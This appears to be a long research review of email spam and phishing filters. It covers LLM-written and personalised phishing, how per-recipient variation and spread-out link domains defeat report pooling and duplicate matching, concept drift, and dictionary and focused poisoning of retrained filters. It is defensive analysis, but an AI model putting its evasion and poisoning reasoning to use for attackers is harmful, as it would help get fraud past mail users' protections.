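When Hakim and colleagues divided DataPhish 2025 at random into training and test sets, 96% of the test emails had the original or another rewrite of the same message in the training set. A detector can then score well on LLM-written phishing by recognising messages similar to those it was trained on, which can make it look better than it is. They avoided this by keeping each original and all its rewrites in the same set.

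Most of these experiments are also limited because they tested little except text. Rewriting the text doesn't change the evidence that a real mail service has about the sender and the links. SpamAssassin's results with and without headers give some idea of how much this evidence can matter. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Bisztray and Gruschka (2025) created 23,100 LLM-written variants of phishing, spam and legitimate mail with senders, links and attachments, so researchers can test detectors with and without this information.

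### Results from commercial filters

Tests on commercial filters are rare, and their results disagree widely. Teesside University's *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* reports a test of three webmail services with 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4. Yahoo blocked 90% of them, Gmail 14% and Outlook 4%, which is only two or three emails. The summary gives no results for comparable human-written phishing, so the test does not show whether using GPT-4 made any difference.

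In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) compared human-written and LLM-written emails in a larger phishing exercise at a German university. The university exempted their server from filtering so that they could measure how many people clicked. When they did run the emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged 1 of 3,949.

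LLMs can't be the whole explanation for this failure, because the filter also let the human-written emails through. The emails also lacked much of the evidence a real attack might provide. Their links led to a page of advice on avoiding phishing, so a filter that opened the links would have found nothing harmful. The sending domains belonged to a supervised exercise and had no history of abuse. Czybik and colleagues note, however, that they reused sender names across many messages, which the filter could have used to recognise the campaign reliably.

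LLM writing did not make generic messages more persuasive either. When everyone in a group received the same message, 3.7% clicked on the LLM-written one and 4.1% on the human-written one. One message was a survey invitation and the other a password reset, so this is not a test of rewriting. It does suggest that fluent prose has limited value when the story is unremarkable.

In tests by Afane and colleagues, Gmail caught about 80% of the most evasive Nazario rewrites, but it caught only 14% of the GPT-4 emails in the Teesside test. That gap of about 66 points is much larger than the 18 points of recall that Gmail lost when Afane and colleagues rewrote the messages. The sender, origin and links of the mail may therefore have affected these results more than its wording did. No published comparison settles this for a current commercial filter. Such a comparison would need matched human-written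 and LLM-written messages that an operator received from the same kinds of senders with the same kinds of links.

### Why AI authorship is a poor sign of fraud

If attackers use LLMs, a filter could try to detect LLM-written text instead of phishing. This would have worked well when few other people used LLMs. Suppose an LLM wrote 60% of phishing and 2% of legitimate mail. Knowing that an LLM wrote a message would then add ln 30, or 3.4, to the log-odds that it is phishing. If the LLM-written share of legitimate mail rises to 40%, that knowledge adds only 0.4. An LLM-written message can make an honest request, so detecting LLM text helps only while attackers and legitimate senders use LLMs at very different rates.

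In the Teesside University test, Yahoo blocked 90% of the GPT-4 phishing emails, but also between 58% and 66% of the legitimate emails that AI had written. It was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to block a phishing email as a legitimate one. Yahoo may have been reacting to the AI-written style or to the accounts that the researchers used. Either way, applying the same standard to ordinary mail would have blocked many emails that people wanted.

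The Teesside researchers propose a more specific approach. They trained a model called XGBoost to recognise phishing from 47 features of writing style, including commands, sentence structure and pronoun use. It was 96% accurate on their own small collection, which would correspond to an MCC of about 0.92 if the errors were evenly divided. The same detector appears as XGBoost in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, where its MCC was 0.1653 on one set of rewrites and 0.0049 on the other. The style that separated phishing from legitimate mail in one collection evidently did not do so in others.

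General detectors of AI writing have a similar weakness. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) argues that they may do well in tests because they have learned to tell particular datasets apart rather than to recognise machine authorship. Even their advertised error rates would be too high for email. Turnitin, whose product checks student work, claims to flag fewer than 1% of human-written documents by mistake. If people had written all 999,000 legitimate messages in the earlier example, a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms. Legitimate messages written by an LLM would add to the total.

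*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) distinguishes between estimating how much of a large collection is AI-written and judging a single message, which is harder. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written messages and 10% of human-written ones. If it flags 50% of a large collection, about half of the collection is AI-written, because half of 90% plus half of 10% is 50%. The missed AI-written messages offset the wrongly flagged human-written ones in the total, but one in ten flagged messages was still written by a person. The study that Wang describes estimates that AI generates more than 51% of spam. Even if that figure is correct, it is of little use for filtering without an estimate of how much legitimate mail AI generates.

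A block on AI-written mail would also be easy to evade. An attacker could go back to writing by hand, or to copying real business letters, and lose little except speed. The block would mostly affect people who use an LLM to correct their English or draft routine replies, and they would have no reason to suspect it was why their mail wasn't arriving.

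## Writing a different message for each recipient

A rewritten message may get past a filter that scores words, but thousands of identical copies from an unfamiliar sender are still evidence of spam or phishing. Filters have used this evidence for decades. Attackers can remove it by sending each recipient a different message.

### How filters use repetition

The simplest way to block copies of a known bad message is an exact fingerprint. A program turns each message into a short string of characters, which is always the same for identical messages. Once an operator knows that one copy is bad, the filter can block the others by comparing strings, without analysing the text. Mistakes are very rare because two different messages almost never have the same fingerprint. But changing one character produces a completely different string, so an attacker can defeat the method by adding each recipient's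 name.

Near-duplicate matching, which recognises a message because it closely resembles a known bad one, tolerates small changes. One common version divides each message into overlapping sequences of words and calculates how many sequences two messages share:

similarity = sequences found in both messages / sequences found in either message

This ratio is the Jaccard similarity. A 100-word message contains 97 four-word sequences. Changing one word in the middle alters four of them, so the two versions share 93 of 101 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.92. Changing five widely separated words lowers it to 77 of 117, or 0.66. A filter that treats anything above 0.6 as a match would recognise both edited versions. Comparing every new message in full with millions of old ones would be slow, so filters store a fuzzy fingerprint, a compact summary that is similar for similar messages.

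If the attacker replaces most of the wording, the measured similarity between messages falls almost to zero, although a reader would recognise the same offer. If the operator accepted much weaker matches, the filter would also catch legitimate receipts, delivery notices and meeting invitations, because they share a lot of standard text.

Clustering applies the same idea to mail that nobody has judged yet. A program groups messages with similar text, headers or sending domains, so the operator or another part of the filter can assess each group as a whole. A few hundred near-identical messages from unrelated addresses look suspicious even if each one looks harmless on its own.

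Repetition also makes user reports more useful. One report is weak evidence, since people sometimes report newsletters they signed up for. But if the filter can match reports from 20 people to copies of the same message, it can block the remaining copies.

### Randomised copies before language models

Spammers were already varying their messages in the mid-2000s. In CRN's *Surviving the Spam Storm*, Scott Petry, the founder of the rival filtering company Postini, doubted that Gmail could rely on its users' reports. He argued that by the time a filter had a fingerprint for a reported message, the spam had changed, and that no two copies were alike. Gmail's product manager, Keith Coleman, answered that reports also counted against the IP address that had sent the message. Both could be right, because randomising the text stops a filter from grouping reports by text but not by sender.

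From a template with ten places to vary and three alternatives for each, a simple program can produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different messages. However, the text between those places stays the same, so a fuzzy fingerprint may still match them. Random combinations also tend to read badly, and varying more places makes the message less convincing.

An LLM largely removes this trade-off because it can vary a message's order, length, tone and pretext, and every version can still read well. One recipient might get a question about an invoice and another an invitation to view a document. At the 0.17 cents per message that Josten and Weis paid for their rewrites, 1,000 versions would cost $1.70.

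Spammers have sent individually written messages in bulk, though the clearest case used website contact forms and chat windows rather than email. TechSpot describes AkiraBot, a program that used an OpenAI model to write unique messages advertising search-engine services. It reached more than 80,000 sites in four months, and researchers at SentinelLabs found that it got past spam filters. A mail service might have caught more of the messages, because it also has the record of the sending address and domain.

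### What variation does to pooled reports

Suppose a filter blocks a message after 20 people report it, and 1% of recipients report it. If an attacker sends 100,000 identical copies, the 20th report comes after about 20/0.01 = 2,000 have arrived, and the filter blocks the other 98,000.

If the attacker instead divides the 100,000 messages into 1,000 variants and sends each to 100 people, each variant draws about one report. The chance that any variant reaches 20 reports is negligible, so all 100,000 messages arrive. Recipients still send about 1,000 reports in total, 50 times as many as the filter needed before, but the filter counts the reports for each variant separately.

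Even imperfect matching of the variants restores some protection. If near-duplicate matching sorts them into ten groups of 10,000 messages, about 2,000 from each group arrive before it reaches 20 reports, or about 20,000 in total. If all the variants link to the same domain, the filter can pool reports by domain instead of by text, which brings the total back down to about 2,000.

| What the attacker sends | How the filter pools reports | Messages that arrive |
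|---|---|---|
| One template | By exact text | About 2,000 |
| 1,000 variants | By exact text | 100,000 |
| 1,000 variants | By similar text, in ten groups | About 20,000 |
| 1,000 variants with one link domain | By link domain | About 2,000 |

The attacker needs far fewer than 1,000 variants. With 100 variants of 1,000 messages each, a variant gets ten reports on average and has about a 0.3% chance of reaching 20.

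Lowering the threshold would block some legitimate mail and still let some spam through. If the filter blocked a message after one report, and 0.1% of recipients report a typical legitimate mailing, a club newsletter sent to 100 people would have a 10% chance of being blocked. A spam variant sent to 100 people, 1% of whom report it, would have a 63% chance, and some copies would arrive before the report did. The filter gets too few reports from 100 copies to tell the two apart reliably, whereas with 2,000 identical copies of each, the spam would draw about 20 reports and the newsletter about 2.

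The example assumes that people report a message as soon as it arrives. But a fast campaign can finish before most recipients have opened their mail, and the filter can then only remove the copies still in mailboxes. Varying the text also makes removal harder, because the filter has to identify which messages to remove.

Some evidence suggests that attackers vary the visible parts of a campaign more than the infrastructure behind them. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports figures from Cofense, a company that sells phishing protection. In 2025, 76% of the first links in the attacks Cofense identified appeared only once across its customers. But 94% of those one-off links used infrastructure that Cofense had seen before, so only about one in twenty of all first links was both unique and on infrastructure new to Cofense.

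The true share is probably higher, because Cofense can count only the attacks it found, and those that reuse nothing are the hardest to identify. Pooling by link also cannot catch messages that contain no link. Of the malicious emails Cofense identified, it classified 18% as conversational attacks, which ask the recipient to reply or carry out a routine task.

### Whether personalised messages persuade more people

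Attackers sometimes vary a message only to make the copies different. Personalising it also adds facts about the recipient, which could make it more convincing. Until recently, doing this for thousands of people took too much work. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) needed about 34 minutes per person to research a target and write an email by hand. Their software did both for about four cents.

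They tested it on 101 people who had signed up through flyers and mailing lists at universities. The participants expected targeted marketing emails and did not know that the researchers would record clicks. Each received one of four kinds of message:

- text adapted from ordinary spam, on which 12% clicked;
- an email by human experts, on which 54% clicked;
- an email that an LLM had researched and written alone, on which 54% clicked;
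- an LLM email that people could correct before it went out, on which 56% clicked.

The difference between the spam and the other three is too large to be chance. The comparison between the LLM and the experts is much less certain. Each group had about 25 people, so a click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 71%. The experts' result also depends partly on a formatting error that changed how the link appeared in 11 of their 24 emails. Of the people who received those emails, 72% clicked. The figures imply that only 5 of the other 13 (38%) did.

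The spam and the LLM emails differed in their stories as well as in personalisation, so the experiment does not show how much personalisation helped. It probably did help, because about 40% of the people who commented on the LLM emails mentioned it as a reason for trusting them, compared with about 20% for the experts' email and nobody for the spam. The participants had told the researchers their university and field, which made it easier for the software to find the right person.

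These results have since been presented as more general than they are. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) describes a report in which the security company Kaseya gives click rates of 54% for AI-generated phishing and 12% for standard phishing. The numbers match those of Heiding and colleagues, which came from two groups totalling about 50 people.

The effect was smaller in a much larger exercise at a German university, where Czybik and colleagues sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees. Software searched the web for each person's email address, and LLMs running on the researchers' own computer used the results to write a personal message for about three cents. Of the people who received one, 10.4% clicked. The published rate of 10.0% includes messages that were never delivered. A senior researcher who spent seven minutes on each email got clicks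 from 24 of 99 people.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalising messages with an LLM nearly tripled the click rate, from about 4% for generic messages. But the personalised messages went only to people with public information online, and most of the people who received generic messages had none. The table shows the percentage who clicked in smaller groups, which allow a fairer comparison.

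| Public information about the recipient | Personalised by an LLM | Generic, written by an LLM | Generic, written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not sent | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Least | 12.7 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Medium | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Most | 6.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

Among people with public information, an average of about 7% clicked on the generic LLM message and 5% on the human one. Compared with these rates, personalisation multiplied the click rate by between 1.5 and 2.1, whereas the headline figure is almost 3. This estimate is also rough, since the generic rates in the lower three rows come from only about 100 people each, but it is a better guide because it compares similar people.

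Personalisation barely helped with the people the software had found the most about. Czybik and colleagues found that when the LLM had a long profile, it paraphrased more and used fewer specific details, so the email became vaguer. These people may also have been more careful, or more used to unsolicited invitations. The click rates could have been higher elsewhere, since the university had warned its staff to expect a phishing exercise and the researchers used fairly small open models.

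In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used social media posts instead of web pages about people's work. They collected public posts from 200 Instagram profiles and used five LLMs to write 17,916 emails based on them. Ten to fifteen posts per person were enough, because further posts added little new information. The researchers did not send the emails to anyone. Seventy people recruited online rated either a sample of these emails or real phishing emails, along with legitimate office emails from the Enron collection.

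On a suspicion scale from 1 to 5, the raters gave the LLM emails an average of 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. The people who rated the LLM emails found them less suspicious than the legitimate emails, which scored 3.11.

These ratings do not show that the targets would have been fooled, because the raters were reading other people's mail and could not check whether its details were true. A typical LLM-written email named 17 to 50 people, places, organisations and similar items, but only one or two came from the target's posts, and the LLM had invented most of the rest. The real phishing emails were an easy standard to beat, because they came from a database of reported emails and somebody had already recognised each one as phishing. The legitimate emails may also have looked odd to strangers who knew nothing about the senders' work.

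### Persuading people and passing filters

None of these experiments measured whether personalised messages get past filters more often. Heiding and colleagues edited the spam text until every mail program they tried accepted it, so that filters would not affect the comparison. The German university's filter did not affect the click rates there either. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty for attackers is once again delivering the message rather than writing it.

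Suppose that in the earlier example, 4% of recipients click on a generic message and 10% on a personalised one. If the filter blocks identical generic copies after 2,000 have arrived, the attacker gets 80 clicks. If the messages are personalised but share a link domain, the filter stops them at the same point and the attacker gets 200 clicks. If the messages are generic but the filter can't connect them, all 100,000 arrive and the attacker gets 4,000 clicks. Getting every message delivered therefore multiplies the clicks by 50, compared with 2.5 for better persuasion.

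A more convincing message can also weaken a filter that relies on user reports, because fewer recipients notice the fraud. If the share who report it halves from 1% to 0.5%, then on average 4,000 copies arrive before the 20th report instead of 2,000. None of these experiments measured how often recipients reported the messages, which would have been at least as useful as the click rate for judging the effect on filters.

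An attacker can also spread the links across many domains. In the example, delivering all 100,000 messages would take more than 50 domains. Because filters block domains that send too much, Heiding and colleagues included the cost of extra domains in their estimate of an attacker's costs, at about one cent per email. At that rate, domains for 100,000 messages would cost $1,000, and researching and writing the messages would cost another $4,000. New domains also lack a good record, so buying more does not guarantee delivery.

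Personalised messages seem to leave little text for a filter to match. When Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues compared the words in different emails to the same person, the average Jaccard similarity was between 0.20 and 0.23, which is far too low for near-duplicate matching. At that level, two emails with 100 distinct words each would share about 33 to 37 of them, many of them words like "the" and "your". But the LLMs had been told to use a different pretext for each of these emails, whereas an attacker might use the same one for everybody. The researchers did not publish the similarity between messages to different people in the same campaign, which is the comparison that matters for a filter.

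LLMs repeat some phrases. In the emails that Claude wrote to the same person, 39% of two-word sequences were repeats, compared with 18% for Gemma, although Gemma wrote more emails. But repeated phrases are a poor sign of fraud, for the same reason that other signs of AI authorship are.

The lack of similar copies may also make filters harder to train. Miyamoto, Iimura and Michishita (2026), in *An LLM Agent-Based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures*, studied phishing aimed at people with authority in an organisation, such as senior university staff. They argue that pattern recognition needs many similar samples, and that attackers send too few of these tailored messages to provide them. Their argument is most convincing for attacks on a handful of executives. When attackers send thousands of tailored messages, a trained filter may still find features they share, as it did in the tests by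 Hakim and colleagues, even if no two messages match.

### How much malicious mail language models write

Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence from real mail in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, the study that Wang describes. They analysed hundreds of thousands of messages that Barracuda's systems detected between February 2022 and April 2025, and estimated that by the end of this period LLMs were writing at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the BEC messages.

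Nobody can be certain whether a person or an LLM wrote a particular message, so the researchers measured their detectors' mistakes on mail from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They assumed that people had written all of it. If a detector flagged any of this mail as LLM-written, the detector was almost certainly wrong.

Suppose a detector flags 1% of the mail from before ChatGPT and 41% of the mail in a later month. If people still write as they did before, false positives account for at most about one point of the 41, and LLMs wrote the other 40. The true share would be higher if the detector also missed some LLM-written messages. Hao and colleagues tested three detectors on the old mail and on LLM emails they had generated. They describe their estimates as conservative because they based them on the detector with the fewest false positives. The method could still overestimate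 the share if human spammers had started to write more like LLMs, for example by copying text from them.

Greenberg reports in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* that the estimated AI-generated share of spam rose steadily until early 2024, jumped in March and fluctuated afterwards, while the share of BEC rose slowly throughout. A few large senders might have caused the jump in spam by changing their methods at about the same time. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, told Channel Insider that BEC must be adapted more carefully to the victim's situation, and that people still wrote the vast majority of it.

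Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* reports that LLM-written emails were more formal than human-written ones but no more urgent. Some spam messages appeared to be reworded versions of each other. The researchers suggest that attackers were testing which wording got past filters and which persuaded more people to click, much as marketers use A/B testing to compare versions of an advertisement.

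The rewording fits that explanation, but attackers who only wanted to avoid near-duplicate matching, and never compared the results, would have sent messages that look the same. Hao told TechRepublic that evading filters was one of the attackers' main purposes. The text alone doesn't confirm this. The sample also can't show whether the rewording worked, because it contains only mail that Barracuda detected.

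This limitation matters less for estimating LLMs' share of all spam than for estimating their share of the spam that got through. Suppose LLMs write half of all spam, and a filter catches 99% of human-written spam and 90% of LLM-written spam. LLMs would then account for 48% of the detected spam, close to their true share, but 91% of the spam the filter missed. If the filter caught both kinds equally well, LLMs would account for half of the missed spam. Their share of the detected spam would be almost the same in either case, so it can't be used to tell whether LLMs help spammers get past the filter.

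The sample is also limited because most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, and attackers may use LLMs more often when they write in languages they don't know. Miyamoto and colleagues cite an analysis by the security company Proofpoint of about 240 million fraudulent emails from May 2025, more than 80% of which targeted Japanese speakers. Proofpoint attributes this largely to LLMs' ability to write natural Japanese, but the number of emails doesn't show whether LLMs wrote them.

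No later study has repeated the measurement with a comparable method. Barracuda (2026) still cited the April 2025 estimate in February 2026. The Kaseya report that ITPro describes gives much higher figures, with AI content in 83% of phishing emails and 40% of BEC attacks. But Kaseya took these figures from other industry research and counted any use of AI, which could include correcting the grammar in a message a person wrote. The difference between 14% and 40% of BEC may therefore come from a broader definition as well as growth.

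## Ageing models, retraining, and corrupted training data

Mail changes over time, so a filter trained on last year's mail has no examples of this year's. LLM-written phishing is a recent case of this old problem. The standard remedy is to retrain the filter on newer mail, but that mail must be labelled correctly, and attackers can supply some of it.

### Testing on later mail

Many published tests split a collection of mail at random, train a filter on one part and test it on the other. Both parts then contain messages from every month in the collection, so, as with DataPhish 2025, the filter may have trained on near-copies of the test messages. If a spammer sent 1,000 similar messages in June, a random 70:30 split puts about 700 of them in the training set. In real use, the filter would have had no examples when the first of them arrived. To measure how a filter ages, researchers have to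 train it on mail up to a certain date and test it on later mail.

According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a guide for researchers, random and time-ordered splits measure different things, and only a time-ordered split measures what matters to an operator, which is how well a filter handles messages newer than those it was trained on. Data collected at a single moment can't show drift, however the researcher splits it.

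*No Time Like the Present* (2022) measured how the age of training data affects software that moderates online comments. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.632 when its training comments came from the same period as the test comments, and 0.590 when they were all older. The version trained on older comments got sharply worse in early 2020, when people began to write about the pandemic. Testing an email filter on messages newer than its training data measures the combined effect of this kind of drift and evasion by attackers.

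### How a mailbox changes from day to day

A single accuracy figure for a long test period can still hide a lot of variation. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* includes one user's records from a month in which spam made up between 32% and 90% of each day's mail. The starting term in the log-odds formula would range from about -0.8 to 2.2 over that month, so no fixed value can be right on all of those days. The difference of 3.0 is equal to the evidence from one word that is 20 times more common in spam than in legitimate mail.

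The share of spam also affects which of two filters is better. Suppose each delivered spam message carries a penalty of 1 and each blocked legitimate message a penalty of 10. Filter A misses 5% of spam and blocks 1% of legitimate mail, while filter B misses 10% of spam and blocks no legitimate mail. If 800 of 1,000 messages are spam, A misses 40 and blocks 2 legitimate messages, for a total penalty of 60, while B misses 80, for a total of 80. If only 400 are spam, A's total is 80 and B's is 40. The true penalty for blocking a legitimate message is uncertain too, and differs between users. Fawcett therefore recommends comparing filters over a range of penalties and spam shares.

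The content of spam changes in several ways at once. Fawcett searched a 2002 archive for words that were unusually common in particular weeks. Some recurred throughout the archive, some belonged to a scam that surged for a week, and "christmas" became common late in the year. In April 2003, spammers heavily advertised playing cards that showed Iraq's most wanted men. The campaign soon faded, and few of its words remained useful for recognising spam. Training only on recent weeks therefore loses evidence about topics that return every year, while training on everything keeps many words that no longer help identify spam.

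### Old collections and new mail

Researchers can't easily follow these changes because few people will publish their legitimate mail. *E-PhishGen* (Pajola, Pizzi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 papers on phishing detection and found that most relied on the same few collections, largely from before 2010. One message in the popular SpamAssassin collection offers a holiday package and a Pentium PC. *A Comprehensive Reexamination of Phishing Research from the Security Perspective* (Das, Baki and colleagues, 2019) had already criticised the reliance on old mail. Some labels are also wrong. Toth and colleagues found that one "phishing" message in the Nazario collection was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

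Pajola and colleagues trained six types of model on each of eight datasets and tested them on all eight. Logistic regression trained on CEAS, a collection from 2008, had an F1 score of 0.98 on other mail from CEAS but between 0.27 and 0.68 on the other datasets. Every type of model had the smallest average loss when trained on TREC, by far the largest dataset, with 123,232 messages.

They then trained each model on all eight datasets and tested it on 11,502 English emails that GPT-4o-mini had written for invented companies and employees. No model scored above 0.75, and a filter that blocked everything would have scored 0.69, because 52% of the test emails were phishing. The models trained only on Chataut, a dataset in which 80% of the messages are phishing, appear to have blocked nearly everything. They scored between 0.69 and 0.71, and their scores on the older datasets were also close to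 those of a filter that blocks all mail.

These results show that filters often fail on unfamiliar mail, but they don't show that age is the cause. An LLM wrote both the phishing and the legitimate messages in the new test, so its style may have contributed to the errors as much as the newer subjects did. Pajola and colleagues also acknowledge that in their comparisons between older datasets, the training mail was sometimes newer than the test mail.

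Jáñez-Martino and colleagues (2023) came closer to isolating the effect of age in *A review of spam email detection* by taking their test spam from a single archive. They trained 20 filters on five collections dated between 2000 and 2010, then tested them on the archive's English spam from 2010 and 2018. Twelve filters caught less of the newer spam, though the change was tiny for one of them, and eight caught more. The table shows the percentage caught by one type of filter, a support vector machine.

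| Training collection | Spam from 2010 | Spam from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam (2000) | 64.3 | 52.2 |
| SpamAssassin (2002–2006) | 75.5 | 80.4 |
| Enron-Spam (2006) | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| TREC (2007) | 86.4 | 97.2 |
| CSDMC (2010) | 88.3 | 75.8 |

The filter trained on the newest collection lost 12.5 points, while the one trained on TREC gained almost 11. But the archive contains only spam, so a filter can do well on it by blocking too much unfamiliar mail. When Jáñez-Martino and colleagues tested the TREC filter on Ling-Spam, it blocked 74% of the legitimate messages, so its 97.2% is poor evidence that it had aged well.

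### Accuracy by year

In *AURA*, Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026) tested one filter on mail from each year between 2015 and 2025. The filter first scores the links in a message, then analyses the text with DistilBERT if the result is uncertain or there are no links. They trained the email part on eight collections, six of them from 2010 or earlier. On a random held-out sample of those collections, the filter had an F1 score of 0.986. The table shows its recall, in percent, on phishing from the Nazario archive and on messages from a spam trap, a set of addresses that exist only to attract spam.

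| Year | Phishing | Spam trap |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 97.4 | 95.2 |
| 2017 | 99.3 | 94.1 |
| 2019 | 98.1 | 92.8 |
| 2021 | 95.6 | 95.0 |
| 2023 | 94.7 | 93.3 |
| 2025 | 91.3 | 93.1 |

The filter missed 0.7% of the phishing from 2017 and 8.7% of the phishing from 2025. Its recall on the spam-trap mail varied between 92.6% and 97.5% over the 11 years, without a clear trend.

Berjawi and colleagues suggest that recent phishing is harder to catch because attackers use more convincing domains and get help from LLMs. LLMs can't explain all of the decline, because recall on phishing had already fallen to 94.6% in 2022 and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year.

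Part of the trend may also come from the training data. One of the eight collections, by Toth and colleagues, includes phishing from the Nazario archive up to about 2021, along with LLM rewrites. The training set may therefore have contained close copies of some older test messages, which would make the filter look better on the early years than on the later ones. But many of the links that Berjawi and colleagues used for training were from 2024 and 2025, so a filter trained entirely on old data might have declined more.

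All the legitimate test mail came from Enron, and one of the training collections, TREC 2005, is also based on Enron mail. Even with this advantage, the published figures imply that the filter wrongly blocked about 5.5% of the legitimate messages in the phishing test. The test also does not measure the effect of changes in legitimate mail since Enron. In experiments by Hakim and colleagues, those changes did more damage than LLM-written phishing.

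Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, found a larger loss for filters that examine only links. They took about 10,000 links from each of four datasets and trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The table shows the percentage of phishing links it caught. Where the training and test years match, they trained and tested the model on different parts of the same dataset.

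| Training year | Tested on 2016 | Tested on 2019 | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 86.3 | 56.2 | 65.9 | 56.9 |
| 2019 | not reported | 83.1 | 75.9 | 68.1 |
| 2021 | not reported | not reported | 78.4 | 68.9 |

Newer training data helped in every comparison, although moving from 2019 to 2021 data barely improved the result on links from 2024. The model trained on 2016 links did worse on links from 2019 than on links from 2021, so age isn't the only cause of errors. This difference probably arose because the datasets came from different sources.

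Fernando and Komninos also tried to keep an old model useful without retraining it, by reversing its decision when a link more closely resembled the opposite class. For the 2016 model, this raised detection of 2024 links from 56.9% to 74.1% and lowered the false positive rate from 19.3% to 10.3%. A mail filter could not block messages on this evidence alone, because the model wrongly flags about a tenth of legitimate links.

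### Why good test scores and bad mail in the inbox are compatible

Suppose 1,000 phishing messages arrive in a day. Of these, 980 belong to familiar campaigns, and the filter catches 99.5% of them. The other 20 belong to a new campaign, and the filter catches only 20% of those. It misses about 5 familiar messages and 16 new ones, so its overall recall is still 97.9%. But the new campaign, which makes up 2% of the phishing, accounts for about three quarters of the phishing that reaches inboxes. In a test with a random split, some of the new campaign would be in the training set, so the filter's measured recall would probably be even higher.

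Recipients judge the filter by the messages it missed. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (2025) describes phishing that employees at five companies reported over ten months, after it had passed every layer of security. The filters' recall on this collection is zero because it contains only their failures, but they could still have caught nearly all of the phishing sent to those companies.

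### What limits retraining

Lowd and Meek restored their filters' accuracy by retraining them on padded spam, but they had correct labels for all of it before the next attack. Operators usually get labels late, and only for some messages.

Das and colleagues note that phishing attacks usually last only a few days or weeks. In *The War Against Spam* (2007), an account of Gmail's early defences, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen report that the source and content of a determined campaign can change every hour. The networks that send phishing also change. In *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024), Barracuda got the best results by counting recent good and bad mail in windows measured in days.

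Suppose a campaign lasts three days, sends mail at a steady rate and never changes. If the operator retrains once a week and gets correct labels immediately, the updated filter will be ready in time for about 21% of the campaign's messages on average. Retraining every day raises this to 83%. If the labels take a day to arrive, the figures fall to about 10% with weekly retraining and 50% with daily retraining. Even frequent retraining can't help against a campaign that ends before its labels arrive.

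Missing labels can do more harm than late ones, because many people never report spam. Suppose a new campaign gets 10,000 messages into inboxes and 1% of the recipients report them. If the operator treats all unreported mail as legitimate, the next training set will contain 100 copies labelled as spam and 9,900 labelled as legitimate. If that set has equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, a phrase that occurs only in this campaign will lower a message's spam score by ln 99, or about 4.6. The phrase had no effect before, so retraining has made the filter more likely to deliver the campaign.

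Taylor and colleagues warn of this problem, and add that labels for blocked mail are even worse because many users rarely look in the spam folder. If a filter wrongly blocks a newsletter and nobody moves it out of the spam folder, each later copy can become another training example of spam. Gmail could have helped users find such mistakes by listing the least suspicious messages in the spam folder first. But Taylor and colleagues point out that spammers could also have used this order to see how close their test messages had come to the inbox.

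Gmail used several rules of thumb to choose safer training examples, but Taylor and colleagues do not describe them. They also recommend semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled messages and many unlabelled ones, for example by treating close matches to a reported message as probable spam.

### Teaching a filter to block ordinary words

Attackers can exploit retraining by sending mail that they expect the operator to train the filter on. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) distinguishes attacks that get malicious mail delivered from attacks that get legitimate mail blocked. The second kind can also help a spammer, because people who keep losing wanted messages may turn the filter off.

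Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) tested two attacks of the second kind on SpamBayes, the free filter that Wittel and Wu had also studied. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on the mail it receives. The attacker could write the body of a message but had little control over its headers, and the organisation correctly labelled every attack message as spam. The attacks work because the filter learns from these labels to treat the ordinary words in the messages as evidence of spam.

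In the dictionary attack, each message contains a huge number of words. Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and a colleague's surname occurs in 20 of the legitimate messages and one of the spam messages. The surname is 20 times more common in legitimate mail, so it lowers a message's spam score by 3.0. If 101 attack messages containing the surname are then added to the spam training data, it occurs in 102 of 5,101 spam messages. It is now five times more common in spam, so it raises the score by 1.6. Names and specialist terms are especially vulnerable because they are rare, and they are also the words that Graham considered the best evidence of legitimate mail.

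Nelson and colleagues tested two word lists on the TREC 2005 collection: an English dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most common words in a set of online newsgroup posts. With 101 attack messages in a training set of about 10,000, or 1%, either list caused SpamBayes to misclassify so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from the filter. The newsgroup list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings that also appear in real email. The attacks had little effect on how the filter classified spam.

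Attack messages that were 1% of the training messages made up roughly three quarters of the text in the training set. This estimate comes from the figures for 2%, where attack mail using the newsgroup list contained 6.4 times as many tokens (words and similar units) as all the original mail, and attack mail using the dictionary contained 7 times as many. At 1%, the multiples would be about half as large. Limiting how much text each message could contribute would make this attack much harder.

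The focused attack needs far less text because it aims to block one particular message. For example, a company competing for a contract could send the customer spam containing words that a rival's bid is likely to use, such as the rival's name and products. When the customer's filter is retrained, those words count as evidence of spam, and the bid may go to the junk folder.

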